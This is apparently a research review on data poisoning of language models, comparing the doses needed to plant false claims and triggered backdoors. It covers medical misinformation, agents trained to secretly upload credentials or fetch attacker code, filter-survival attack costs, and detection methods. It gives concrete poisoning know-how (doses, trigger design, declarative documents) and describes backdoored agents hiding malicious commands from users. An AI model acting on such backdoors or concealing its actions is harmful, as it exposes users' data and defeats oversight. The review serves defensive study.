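A false claim about medicine can do harm even if a model rarely repeats it. Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, planted medical misinformation in The Pile, a large public collection of training text. Clinicians judged whether passages from the resulting models were harmful, without knowing which model had produced each one. According to a 2025 summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government site on patient safety, even a small amount of misinformation in the training data could produce harmful models.

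This is a looser standard than repeating a particular falsehood. A model could give harmful advice about a drug without stating the exact claim in the poisoned documents, and the harm might come from many false statements together. The result therefore shows that misinformation can make a model less safe, but it is weaker evidence of how many documents it takes to plant one chosen claim.

Alber and colleagues also counted how often medical terms occur in The Pile. Terms related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most common, and the names of specific medications were among the rarest. If false statements compete with true ones, the same number of poisoned articles should change a model's answers about a rarely mentioned drug more than its answers about blood pressure.

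To catch harmful answers, the researchers compare a model's output with a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships, such as which drug treats which condition. This method doesn't require finding the poisoned documents. It can check only claims about relationships the graph covers, so it suits statements about drugs and diseases better than, for example, a false story about a company.

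### Do false answers lead to false decisions?

To measure how far a false answer affects a decision, Tian and Rizoiu designed a game called Guess the Capital.

A simple program has to pick a country's capital from eight cities, which include the true capital and the false one from the training data. It uses only the model's answers to seven questions such as "Is the capital of France one of these four cities?" Each city has its own pattern of seven answers that would be correct if it were the capital, and the program picks the city whose pattern is closest to the model's answers. Any two patterns differ in exactly four places. For the program to rank the false capital above the true one, at least three of those four answers must match the false capital's pattern, or two if the tie is broken in favour of the false capital.

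The researchers trained eight models on 1,000 added false statements per capital. For comparison, they trained the same models on matching true statements. The table gives results for six of the models, with an arrow from the result after truthful training to the result after false training.

| Model | False capital preferred in direct tests | False capital chosen in the game | True capital chosen in the game |
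|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

Training on the false claim made the eight models choose the false capital in the game only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often, although they preferred that capital in nearly every direct test. Part of this gap arises because the game corrects isolated errors, but the gap also appears in single answers. When a question separated the two capitals, the smallest poisoned model favoured the false one on 42.4% of boards, compared with 27% to 29% for models trained on the truth.

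Adding more false text did not close the gap. With 4,000 statements per capital, the six models tested chose the false capital in 5.3% to 19.6% of games. Removing the true statements from the data did not seem to help either, though the researchers tried this only once for each of two models. So competition from true statements may explain how much text it takes to change a direct answer, but not how much it takes to change a decision.

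Another test suggests why the false answer often has no effect. Tian and Rizoiu asked models about a property of a country's capital, such as the currency used there. One model had learned that the capital of Chile is Berlin. It answered "Chilean peso" when asked only for the currency, but when it had to name the capital first, it answered "Berlin" and then "Euro". Three poisoned models gave the false city's property in 63 of 231 answers when they named the capital first, and in only one when they did not. A model can connect Chile with the peso without using its capital, so the planted fact affects the answer only if the model uses it in its reasoning.

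Poisoning also caused mistakes other than choosing the false capital. Gemma's accuracy in the game fell by 26 points, but it chose the false capital only 10 points more often. Some of the other errors may arise because a third city can best match a mix of answers, some based on the true capital and others on the false one.

Correcting a model's direct answers did not always correct its decisions. In one series, the researchers replaced the true statements with false ones, then trained the models on the truth again. The models preferred the true capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons but chose correctly in only 10.8% of games, below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Models without the false training scored 88.4% after the same correction. The poisoned models seldom chose the false capital after the correction, so the false claim had not persisted. They had mostly played well before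 it, so the correction seems to have disrupted their ability to answer the game's questions. This collapse did not occur when the original poisoning left the true statements in place.

#### A story without its number

Tian and Rizoiu also studied misinformation from real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson. In fact, police had taken legal action against 183 people for a range of fire-related offences, and had charged 24 with deliberately lighting fires.

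The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100 false passages, which made up 1.76% of 256,000 tokens. They then asked for summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires, without mentioning the false claim. They counted an answer as a success if it asserted arrests for arson. Fifteen of 36 answers did, compared with three after training on corrected posts and one after training on neutral text. Only seven of the 15 repeated the number 183, while others gave figures such as 13 or 133. Across the three training runs, the number of false answers ranged from two to eight out of 12.

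The researchers varied the number and the wording separately. When the passages said "arrests for arson", the model asserted arrests in 58% of answers if the number given was the correct one, 24, and in 67% if it was 183. When the passages gave 183 but described charges over alleged deliberate fires, the model often repeated 183 but never asserted arrests. A poisoner may therefore be able to spread a misleading story even if the model does not remember its details.

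The dose was far smaller than in the experiments with capitals, and the model used the claim in free text as well as in direct answers. The false story probably also conflicted with less information, because a small model is unlikely to have learned much about these police figures and the other passages on the subject described different kinds of enforcement. In one run with only 25 false passages, six of 12 answers asserted arrests, about as many as in the matching run with 100. One run cannot show that 25 passages are enough, especially when the results with 100 varied so widely.

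## Are behaviours cheaper to plant than claims?

If models learn new facts slowly, planting a false claim should take more poisoned examples than planting a behaviour. The best-known results seem to fit this prediction, but others don't. Slocum and colleagues typically used 40,000 documents to plant one false belief, whereas Souly and colleagues made models produce gibberish on cue with 250. Other behaviours, though, have needed far more than 250 examples, and some models have learned to make a false statement on cue from about a hundred.

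### 250 documents, in large datasets and small

Souly and colleagues trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, using about 20 tokens of text per parameter. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through this text. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens. They also trained the two smaller models on half and twice the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

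The measure of success was how much adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output. A rise of more than 50 meant the output had visibly broken down. The rise exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so a more than twentyfold drop in the poison's share made little difference. Commercial models train on far more text than the 260 billion tokens of the largest run, so applying the 250-document figure to them is an extrapolation.

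The same pattern appeared in supervised fine-tuning. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present, and increased the dataset from 1,000 examples to 100,000. Success still depended almost entirely on the number of poisoned examples. They also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch into German. Somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

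These counts also depend on the training settings. When the researchers lowered the learning rate for GPT-3.5 Turbo to a sixteenth of its highest setting, the number of examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90. The spacing of the poisoned examples also matters. In one test on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, the researchers filled whole batches of 1,024 with examples of the switch into German. The model needed about four such batches, or some 4,000 examples, to learn the behaviour. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model has to make several successive updates on poisoned data, so examples that share an update each have less effect. An outsider's documents would normally be far apart, so each one would have more effect.

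### Behaviours that need more

An agent is a model that issues commands for a computer to execute, so a planted behaviour can do damage that never appears in the model's replies. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied how the publisher of an agent could plant such a behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on pairs of software-engineering conversations with the same request and the same reply. One conversation in each pair gave the year as 2026 and included an extra command that uploaded the user's credentials. The other gave an earlier year and omitted the command. After training on the full set, the models issued the extra command in at least 99.6% of the test conversations set in 2026, and their replies did not mention it.

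To find how many poisoned examples this takes, the researchers trained the four-billion-parameter model 161 times, using 25 to 3,181 poisoned examples and 795 to 3,181 benign ones. They counted a run as successful if the model issued the command in at least 90% of triggered conversations. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, and success became common from about 1,000. As in the work by Souly and colleagues, the number of poisoned examples predicted success, rather than their share of the data. With the smallest benign set, 750 poisoned examples already made up 49% of the data.

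Near the threshold, success depended largely on chance. Four runs with the same numbers of examples ended with almost identical training losses, but their success rates ranged from 23% to 99.7%. The 23% run counted as a failure, although that model would upload the user's credentials in nearly a quarter of triggered conversations. The threshold of 750 is therefore the number of examples needed to plant the behaviour reliably, and fewer may be enough to make a model dangerous.

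The proportion of benign examples affected how reliably the behaviour was limited to conversations with the trigger. When benign examples were at least as numerous as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models issued the command in no more than 2% of conversations without the trigger. When poisoned examples were in the majority, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, considered an outsider who can tamper with only the pre-training data. They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then used supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning, all on clean data, to turn each into a command-line agent. The planted behaviour was issuing a command that downloads a program from the attacker's address and runs it. One trigger was a string of rare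 characters, which the researchers placed in material attached to an unrelated task. The other was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic, which could easily occur in a user's own request.

Poison made up 0.1% of the tokens, or roughly 500,000 short documents. The researchers gave the finished agent each test prompt 32 times. The table shows how often it issued the command on a single try and the share of prompts on which it did so at least once.

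| Model size | File path, single try | File path, at least once in 32 | Rare string, single try | Rare string, at least once in 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 0.7% | 13.1% | 0.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 10.9% | 51.9% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 50.9% | 92.7% | 1.8% | 10.5% |

The abstract reports the 92.7% as 92%. That figure is a fair measure of the danger if an attacker needs only one success in many tries. The single-try rate of 50.9% is closer to the attack success rates in other studies. With the rare string, the successes were concentrated on a few prompts, and the command appeared at least once in 32 tries on 10.5% of prompts. If every prompt had the same 1.8% chance on each try, that share would be about 44%.

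Clean training after pre-training did not remove the behaviour, and its first stage, supervised fine-tuning, made the behaviour much more visible. In the largest model with the file-path trigger, the 32-try rate rose from 30% after pre-training to 92% after supervised fine-tuning, then barely changed. Hu and colleagues explain that a model fresh from pre-training has not yet learned the agent's conversation format. Fine-tuning taught the model that format, which let it act on the association it had already learned.

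Smaller doses worked poorly. With 2,500 poisoned documents and the rare string, the four-billion-parameter agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts. With twenty times as many documents, the rate was 0.8%. The researchers attribute this drop to noise, since they ran each of these doses only once. They did not try lower doses with the file path, which was a much more effective trigger than the rare string at a dose of 0.1%.

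### Why a behaviour might be cheap

One possible reason is that every poisoned example teaches the same rule, but this doesn't seem to be a full explanation. The documents that Souly and colleagues used contained different ordinary text and different random tokens, and shared only the pattern of gibberish following the trigger, so every update trained the model towards the same behaviour. However, documents that support one false claim also agree with each other, even when there are 40,000 of them. The SilentCall examples were almost completely uniform, with one trigger year and one fixed command, and the model still needed hundreds of them.

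Hu and colleagues tested this more directly by teaching the same rule in two ways. Some poisoned documents were demonstrations, sample conversations in which an assistant encountered the trigger and issued the command. Others were declarations, statements in ordinary technical prose that the trigger called for the command. Both made up 0.1% of the training tokens. In the largest model after all the later training, declarations gave a 32-try rate of 92.7% with the file path, and demonstrations gave 3.2%. With the rare string, the rates were 10.5% and zero.

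The demonstrations came in 32 conversation formats, but not the one the finished agent used. Hu and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach a pattern of response, which ordinary conversations in later training easily overwrite. They suggest that declarations teach something more like a fact, which the model can use to decide what to do in a new setting. If they are right, their most effective method of planting this behaviour worked by planting a false claim about what the trigger means.

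This suggests that a behaviour is easy to plant when the test resembles the training examples. Souly and colleagues put the trigger after ordinary text in both training and testing, so the model only had to continue in the same way. A model that has learned from conversations in one format and must act in another has a task more like applying a planted belief in situations the training documents never described.

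#### No contrary data

The second reason is that a nonsense trigger never appears in ordinary text, so nothing in the rest of the data contradicts the rule. The fraction *f* / (*f* + *t*), where *t* is the number of true statements, roughly matched models' answers about contested facts. For a behaviour, *t* would be the number of examples in which the trigger precedes a normal response. With a nonsense trigger, that number stays at zero however much clean text the developer adds, whereas the number of true statements of a well-known fact grows.

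The results on dataset size fit this explanation. In the fine-tuning experiments on harmful requests, Souly and colleagues matched every poisoned example with a harmful request without the trigger, which the assistant refused. They varied only the number of harmless requests, which had no bearing on what to do after the trigger. A hundred times more data made almost no difference.

Data that opposes the planted output has a much larger effect. Souly and colleagues took two copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo that had learned to switch into German, one from 90 poisoned examples and one from 180, and fine-tuned both on German questions with English answers. A hundred of these examples brought the success rate below 30%, so weakening the behaviour took about as many examples as planting it. In Pythia, similar training reduced the success rate almost to zero. But the researchers knew which behaviour to counter,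 and a developer usually would not.

It is less clear that the trigger has to be rare. The year is an ordinary part of every SilentCall conversation, and the benign conversations differed from the poisoned ones only in the year and the extra command. Adding more benign conversations did not raise the number of poisoned examples the model needed. The attack seems to work as long as no example shows the trigger followed by normal behaviour, even if thousands show something very similar to the trigger. Learning to distinguish one year from another may still partly explain why this behaviour took 750 to 1,000 examples, when a switch into German took fewer than 100. The two experiments used different models, training methods and definitions of success, so the gap could have other causes.

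In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, the rare string was a far less effective trigger than the file paths, the opposite of what this explanation predicts. But the two tests also used different kinds of task. The prompts with file paths were requests to set something up, and one example asked the agent to use a remote setup script. Downloading and running a program is a natural response to that. The prompts with the rare string were for unrelated tasks, and none asked the agent to download or install anything. A clean model never issued the planted command in either test, but it could not have known the attacker's address. It might often have responded to the setup requests with some other download command, in which case the poison only had to supply the address.

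#### An output the model can already produce

The third reason is that a behaviour is easy to plant when the model can already do what the poisoner wants. Any language model can produce random tokens, GPT-3.5 Turbo could already write German, and a model that refuses harmful requests may still have learned the answers in pre-training.

In *AutoBackdoor*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) tested a case in which the model lacked the underlying skill. They tried to make a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model recommend acceptance of any scientific paper containing a trigger. When they trained it directly on poisoned reviews, the success rate stayed below 23%, even with half the data poisoned. When they first taught the model to write ordinary reviews, the same share of poison succeeded up to 56% of the time. The skill therefore seems to matter, but its absence cannot explain why nearly half the attempts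 failed even after this training. The researchers suspect that the trigger has less influence because scientific papers are so long.

Existing skill may explain why some behaviours are easier to plant than others, but it does little to explain any difference between behaviours and claims. A model already has the skill to state a false claim. For example, it can write "450°F", and does so in recipes for other foods, so the difficulty is getting it to write that temperature for cakes.

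The agent behaviours also require the model to learn an unknown fact along with the new habit. A command that sends data to a particular address works only if the model reproduces the address exactly, and the model has never encountered that address before training. A model trained to produce gibberish has no exact wording to learn. This difference might account for some of the extra examples that SilentCall needed, but probably not most of them, since models have learned invented facts from a few dozen exposures or fewer.

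### A false statement on cue

Li and colleagues also trained models to state that McDonald's is a famous AI company. They mixed 10 to 200 poisoned examples with 1,000 clean ones. Each poisoned example contained a natural-sounding trigger phrase and an answer that included the false statement. The table shows how often three models made the statement when the trigger was present.

| Poisoned examples | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen-2.5-7B |
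|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25% | 61% | 13% |
| 50 | 90% | 100% | 23% |
| 100 | 95% | 100% | 44% |
| 200 | 98% | 100% | 63% |

The statement contradicts nearly everything a model has learned about McDonald's, so its content makes it a contested claim. Two of the three models learned to repeat it almost every time from 100 examples, about a tenth of the number needed for the credential upload.

The claim that McDonald's develops AI functions here as a behaviour. The model was meant to respond normally unless the trigger was present, so one that made the claim to every user would have failed. The success rate also does not show whether the models would use the claim elsewhere, for instance by including McDonald's in a portfolio of technology shares. The clean examples and everything the models learned about hamburgers in pre-training did not directly oppose the new rule, because the trigger was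 absent from them. A trigger that produces gibberish avoids conflict with other training data in much the same way.

The most useful test would be to leave out the trigger and ask the model what McDonald's does. If it still describes a restaurant chain, it has learned when to say the false sentence but has not otherwise changed what it says about the company. A poisoner might not care about the difference if many users type the trigger phrase in ordinary conversation, because those users will read the false statement either way.

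The same study allows a rare comparison between planting a claim and planting a behaviour. Li and colleagues also trained the three models to recommend McDonald's whenever a prompt mentioned fast food, again with 1,000 clean examples. With 100 poisoned examples, the success rates were 89% for Llama, 93% for Mistral and 82% for Qwen. The false statement did slightly better than the recommendation on Llama and Mistral, but only about half as well on Qwen. An unpoisoned model might well suggest McDonald's to someone asking about fast food, so the poisoning may not account for all of the recommendation's success. On this evidence, training a model to state a falsehood in response to a trigger takes about as much poisoned data as training other simple behaviours, with large differences between models.

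Qwen's low score was partly due to the choice of trigger. With 100 examples, the success rate for the false statement rose from 44% to 88% when Li and colleagues instead put a conspicuous artificial trigger at the start of each prompt. When they put an artificial trigger at a random position, the rate was 53%. This model seems to learn a trigger more easily when it always appears in the same place, and the artificial trigger's rarity alone gave only a small advantage.

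### 40,000 documents against 250

Planting a belief takes more data than planting a behaviour. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 documents to plant a false claim, 160 times as many as the 250 that trained a model to produce gibberish on cue. Their documents were shorter, so the ratio in tokens is about 48 (20 million against 420,000). For a plausible claim, 2,000 unique documents were enough, still 8 times the 250 used for gibberish.

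How much these ratios matter to an outsider depends on how hard it is to get each document into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated this for text added to public comment sections. They sampled 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use, and simulated the additions without posting anything on live sites. They found comments on 3.4% of the pages. About 71.9% of the simulated comments survived the conversion of pages to plain text, and 5.5% of those survived the filters of an open training dataset. The chance of inclusion is the product:

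0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To have *n* poisoned documents in the final dataset, an outsider would need about *n* / 0.0013 attempts.

| What the outsider plants | Documents | Attempts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 250 | 190,000 |
| A plausible false claim, from 2,000 unique documents | 2,000 | 1.5 million |
| A false claim, from the usual set of documents | 40,000 | 31 million |

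The totals are rough. They include attempts on the 96.6% of pages where Graf and colleagues found no comments, and counting only pages with comments would divide every total by about thirty. On the other hand, they treated every page with comments as open to the attacker, although many require an account and some have protections they could not see. They also tested only one set of filters. None of this changes the ratio between the rows if both kinds of text are equally likely to be included.

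A planted claim may be more likely than a planted behaviour to reach the training data, because some developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this on pages that had passed the filters, claims that one brand is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, but gibberish paired with a trigger survived in only 1.2%. If a developer rewrote the whole dataset, a poisoner would need about 16 million attempts to get 250 examples of gibberish through, but only about 2.4 million to get 2,000 claims through. A behaviour described in ordinary prose, like the declarations in the agent study, might survive rewriting better than gibberish does. But its trigger would also have to survive, and in a test with a different attack the trigger remained in only 6.7% of documents.

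The estimate also counts a comment as equivalent to a document. The simulated comments averaged 37.5 words, or perhaps 50 tokens, while the documents used to plant the gibberish behaviour averaged 1,680 tokens. An outsider would need more than thirty such comments to match the token count of one document. Souly and colleagues did not test whether 250 much shorter texts would have worked.

### How far the comparison can be trusted

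The ratio of 160 comes from comparing experiments that differ in almost every respect. Souly and colleagues planted gibberish while training models from scratch, with the poison scattered among billions of other tokens. Slocum and colleagues used models that had already finished pre-training and gave them a far higher share of poison. Many of the claims they planted contradicted what the models had already learned, but no further training followed that might have weakened the new beliefs.

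The measures of success differ just as much. The gibberish attack succeeded if the model's output became hard to predict after the trigger, whereas a planted belief had to appear in computer code and budgets and persist under argument. Presumably 250 documents would not have been enough if Souly and colleagues had required their models to recognise the trigger in translation or to defend the gibberish when challenged.

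Three pre-training experiments, each with roughly half a million poisoned tokens, allow a closer comparison. In one of them, Graf and colleagues trained models on text that favoured one brand over its rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They counted how often a model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the chosen brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. At the lowest dose, 0.001% of the training data, the largest model would have trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens.

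| Planted in pre-training | Poisoned tokens | Parameters | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | 420,000 | 0.6 to 13 billion | Reliable at every model size |
| A harmful command after a rare string | About 500,000 | 4 billion | At least one success in 32 tries on 1.4% of prompts, after later training |
| A preference for one brand | About 520,000 | 1.3 billion | 63.7% of comparisons favour the brand, against 52.5% without poison; after fine-tuning, 53.6% against 51.3% |

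Gibberish is by far the easiest of the three to plant. The harmful command is also a behaviour, but it hardly worked at this dose, so the type of behaviour evidently matters as much as the distinction between behaviours and claims. The brand preference was easy to detect before fine-tuning and nearly gone afterwards. Souly and colleagues did not train their gibberish models further, but Zhang and colleagues did so for a similar behaviour and found that it could persist.

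Model size may also affect behaviours and claims differently. In the agent study, larger models were more likely to issue the planted command after all the later training. In the brand study, fine-tuning removed more of the preference from larger models. At a dose of 0.1%, the smallest model, with 65 million parameters, kept 7.4 of the 18.6 points the poison had added, and the largest kept 2.6 of 19.0. The two studies used different models and different later training, and none of the brand models was as large as the two largest agents, so this is only a hint that the gap between behaviours and claims could widen with size.

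The most serious problem with the ratio is that only one of its two numbers is close to a minimum. Souly and colleagues found that 100 documents were too few to plant gibberish and 250 were enough, so the minimum with their settings lies between the two. Researchers have not run a similar search for the smallest number of documents that plants a belief. The 40,000 documents were enough, but the result with 2,000 suggests that they were far more than some claims need.

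Planting a fixed answer can take even fewer examples. Hillel and colleagues needed only 200 to plant false answers about invented subjects, about a fifth of the number needed to make the credential upload behaviour reliable.

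## Is a planted claim easier to detect or prevent than a planted behaviour?

A developer who suspects poisoning can look for it in the training data, the model's answers and its weights. A planted behaviour is hard to elicit because testers may never type the trigger, but it is usually easy to recognise, since gibberish or an upload of credentials is obviously wrong. Anyone who asks the right question may get a planted false claim, but it looks like any other answer, and only someone who knows or checks the truth will notice the error.

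### What the training data gives away

A reviewer who saw one of the SilentCall examples could recognise the credential upload as malicious, and a text search for the command would then find the rest. A document that gives 450°F as the baking temperature for cakes is not obviously malicious. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues report that content screens did not flag the false facts in their training data, although another detector did.

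A developer could ask a language model to look for false statements, but the model may report some that aren't there. *When Auditors Fabricate* (2026) describes a test in which a model had to find absurd statements planted in real academic documents. As the workload grew, the model began to report plausible-sounding absurdities it had invented. A developer who trusted those reports might delete sound documents.

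The amount of text may be a better clue. Forty thousand documents about one subject would stand out in most fine-tuning datasets, though probably not in a pre-training collection of billions. The developer can't count on the model to discount doubtful sources. Slocum and colleagues rewrote their documents to cite well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all, and the models learned the false claims about equally well in all three cases.

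### Asking the model

Training on a single claim can make a model bring it up when nobody has asked about it. Slocum and colleagues planted the claim that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, had shown strong trial results and won unanimous approval. In fact, the approval was controversial, and the drug was later withdrawn. The trained model used Relyvrio as an example when a user asked for advice on choosing a career in healthcare policy. Models trained only on the synthetic documents mentioned the planted subject far more often than the original model, even in answers to distantly related questions.

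Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary web text reduced these mentions, especially on questions less related to the subject. Further changes to the training reduced them again, but the models still raised the subject somewhat more often than before training. An outsider's documents would normally be mixed with a great deal of ordinary text, so unprompted mentions are probably more useful for detecting claims planted by a model's publisher than claims planted by an outsider.

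The researchers also told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was. Some models trained only on the synthetic documents named the planted claim. They named it about as often when told the new information was true, so their answers seem to reflect which subject training has made prominent rather than what they represent as false. Models trained with the web text and those further changes could seldom identify the claim from a single question. They did better in a four-turn conversation with a second model that tried to help them without knowing the claim itself.

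Asking a model whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs often revealed the planted claim. This is probably because the synthetic documents used words expressing surprise much more often than ordinary web text does, so the question may work less well on claims planted with other documents.

Slocum and colleagues planted six false claims, one at a time, in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before it answers. They told it to think critically about possible contradictions, but up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made almost no difference to how often it gave the false answers. In one case its reasoning included the fact that 350°F was common advice, but it still answered with the planted 450°F.

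Once a tester has a subject in mind, they can check the model's answers against outside sources. Alber and colleagues' method does this automatically for medicine by comparing statements with a database of established relationships. But a model that answers the direct question correctly may still be poisoned. Tian and Rizoiu found that poisoning pushed decisions in their game towards the false capital even for facts the model got right when asked directly.

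### Would a rise in hallucinations give a claim away?

Learning thousands of new facts lowers a model's accuracy enough for any developer to measure, but the effect of one claim would probably be too small to distinguish from chance variation. If the harm is proportional to the number of facts, the 15-point fall that Kaplan and colleagues measured with 8,000 new facts is about 0.2 extra errors per fact on a test of 10,000 questions. A claim that did a hundred times as much damage would add about 19 errors. At 93% accuracy, scores on two random sets of 10,000 questions would typically differ by about 36 errors by chance.

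Asking the same questions before and after training removes that source of noise, but fine-tuning changes many answers even without poison. In the same researchers' test on the Alpaca instructions, accuracy ended 7.4 points below its peak, so a developer who saw a similar fall would have no particular reason to suspect a planted claim. Forgetting could help reveal thousands of planted false claims, but thousands of true new facts would cause it too.

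A test on closely related facts might be more sensitive, because forgetting is worst where new and old facts overlap. But the developer would have to suspect a claim about baking before choosing questions about baking, and could then ask the model for the oven temperature directly.

Misalignment is another side effect that might serve as a warning. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues compared teaching a model a false claim by telling it to assert the claim with teaching it by describing a world in which the claim was true. The second method produced less misalignment for 11 of 12 claims. A poisoner who plants a claim by describing such a world may therefore leave a weaker warning than one who trains the model to assert it.

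General tests are no better at revealing a planted behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues tested their SilentCall models on 18 benchmarks. The four-billion-parameter model averaged 52.1 before fine-tuning, 45.5 after poisoned training and 44.9 after clean training on the same conversations, so the drop was not a sign of poisoning. Four benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy also failed to separate poisoned models from clean ones. Such tests average results over ordinary prompts, on which the poisoned model behaves normally.

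### Catching a behaviour without its trigger

Pallakonda and colleagues had more success with three other methods, none of which requires the tester to know the trigger.

| Method | What the tester needs | Poisoned models | Clean comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring commands | The commands the agent issues | 100% of malicious commands flagged | 1.73% of legitimate commands flagged |
| Sampling at high temperature | The weights, and a way to recognise the command | Command issued on 2.1% to 4.1% of prompts without the trigger | Command never issued |
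| Measuring weight drift | The base model, and a clean model trained in the same way | 1.5 to 2.2 times the drift of the clean model | 1, by definition |

The monitor has two stages. A small classifier rates each command as safe, worth a warning or critical, and a language model then reads the conversation to decide whether the user's request justified the critical ones. The classifier alone caught the malicious command every time but also flagged 16.35% of legitimate commands. The second stage reduced these false alarms and added about half a second per command on average. The classifier had never trained on the malicious command, but the test used only that one. The perfect score therefore shows that the monitor recognises this command in many different conversations, but how well it would detect others is unknown.

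The temperature setting controls how readily a model picks less probable tokens. At the lowest setting, the poisoned models issued the command on at most 0.6% of prompts without the trigger. At a temperature of 2.0 they issued it more often, while the clean models never issued it in 12,000 trials. The researchers could count these cases because they knew which command to look for, but a real tester would not know. The researchers did not test whether the classifier could recognise the command.

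The third method measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model's weights from those of the base model. Poisoned models moved further than clean ones. To make a fair comparison, however, a tester needs to know how the publisher trained the model, and the publisher could misstate those details.

Testers can detect some poisoned models without a special method. Many models trained on more poisoned examples than benign ones issued the command on more than a tenth of ordinary prompts, often enough that a tester would almost certainly notice.

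Reading the agent's replies would not have revealed the uploads. The poisoned models never mentioned them at the lowest temperature setting. When Pallakonda and colleagues gave the unmodified model the same command and its result, it mentioned the upload in over 90% of its replies.

False claims would be harder to monitor for than planted behaviours. Uploading credentials is suspicious in almost any conversation, but 450°F is the right cooking temperature for some foods. The monitor would have to identify each factual statement in the output, find a reliable source and compare the two. It would also miss a false claim that affects a budget without appearing in it.

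### Traces in the weights

A trigger can leave a trace that a tester can read without running the suspect model. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026), small models learned to answer questions about capital cities correctly even when the user suggested a wrong answer. They also learned to agree with the user when the prompt began with a trigger such as "Quartz ledger:".

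The method looks for tokens to which fine-tuning has made the model unusually sensitive. Let Δ*W* be the change in one of the model's tables of weights, relative to a trusted model, and let *x*<sub>k</sub> be the vector that represents token *k* when it reaches that table. The size of the change for that token is

*σ*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*<sub>k</sub>‖

averaged over the tables at one point in the model. These scores say little on their own, because every fine-tuning run on the same base model tends to affect the same tokens. Scores from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each score with those from clean models:

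*z*(*k*) = (*σ*(*k*) − *μ*(*k*)) / *s*(*k*)

where *μ*(*k*) and *s*(*k*) are the mean and standard deviation for the same token among clean models. The method takes each token's highest *z* from several early layers, ignores punctuation and very short fragments, and names the token with the highest score.

That token was part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in the main test, which covered two model families. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it was "ledger", out of a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. Khilar had fixed the formula before creating the test triggers. In three cases tested both ways, the method found all three triggers with the clean comparison and none without it. A related test for whether a model has any backdoor at first flagged two of six clean models, because they had been trained at a different learning rate. After a correction for the overall size of the weight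 changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model it was tried on.

The method needs the base model, a clean reference model and at least five other clean fine-tuned versions. Khilar tested it only on a simple synthetic task, with the trigger in an eighth of the training prompts, and only on models of up to half a billion parameters. It may not work on larger ones. Khilar cites another weight-based detector whose AUC, a score on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing, fell from 1.00 at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion. Attackers who knew the method could defeat it, in some cases without weakening the backdoor. Finding the trigger doesn't remove the behaviour. When Khilar restored all the weights the method had examined to their original values, the attack still succeeded 97% of the time.

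Planted claims also leave traces in a model's activations. Slocum and colleagues ran a small Qwen model on 2,000 samples of unrelated web text before and after planting a claim. They converted the average difference in activations into words, many of which concerned the planted subject. Like Khilar's method, this requires the original model. A tester can use it to learn what the training was about, but not whether the planted claim was false. The trace was weaker when they used fewer synthetic documents or mixed in more ordinary text.

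To detect falsehood itself, the researchers trained simple classifiers to separate true from false statements using the model's activations. Classifiers trained on general knowledge mostly labelled the planted claims true and the facts they replaced false. In a stricter test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true facts in an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and added 20 subjects they had not planted. They trained each classifier on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. These classifiers caught most of the planted falsehoods, but missed every false claim about events after the model's knowledge cutoff and three of the five plausible claims about earlier events. The researchers also had more success planting plausible claims than implausible ones, so the method works worst on the claims a poisoner is most likely to plant successfully.

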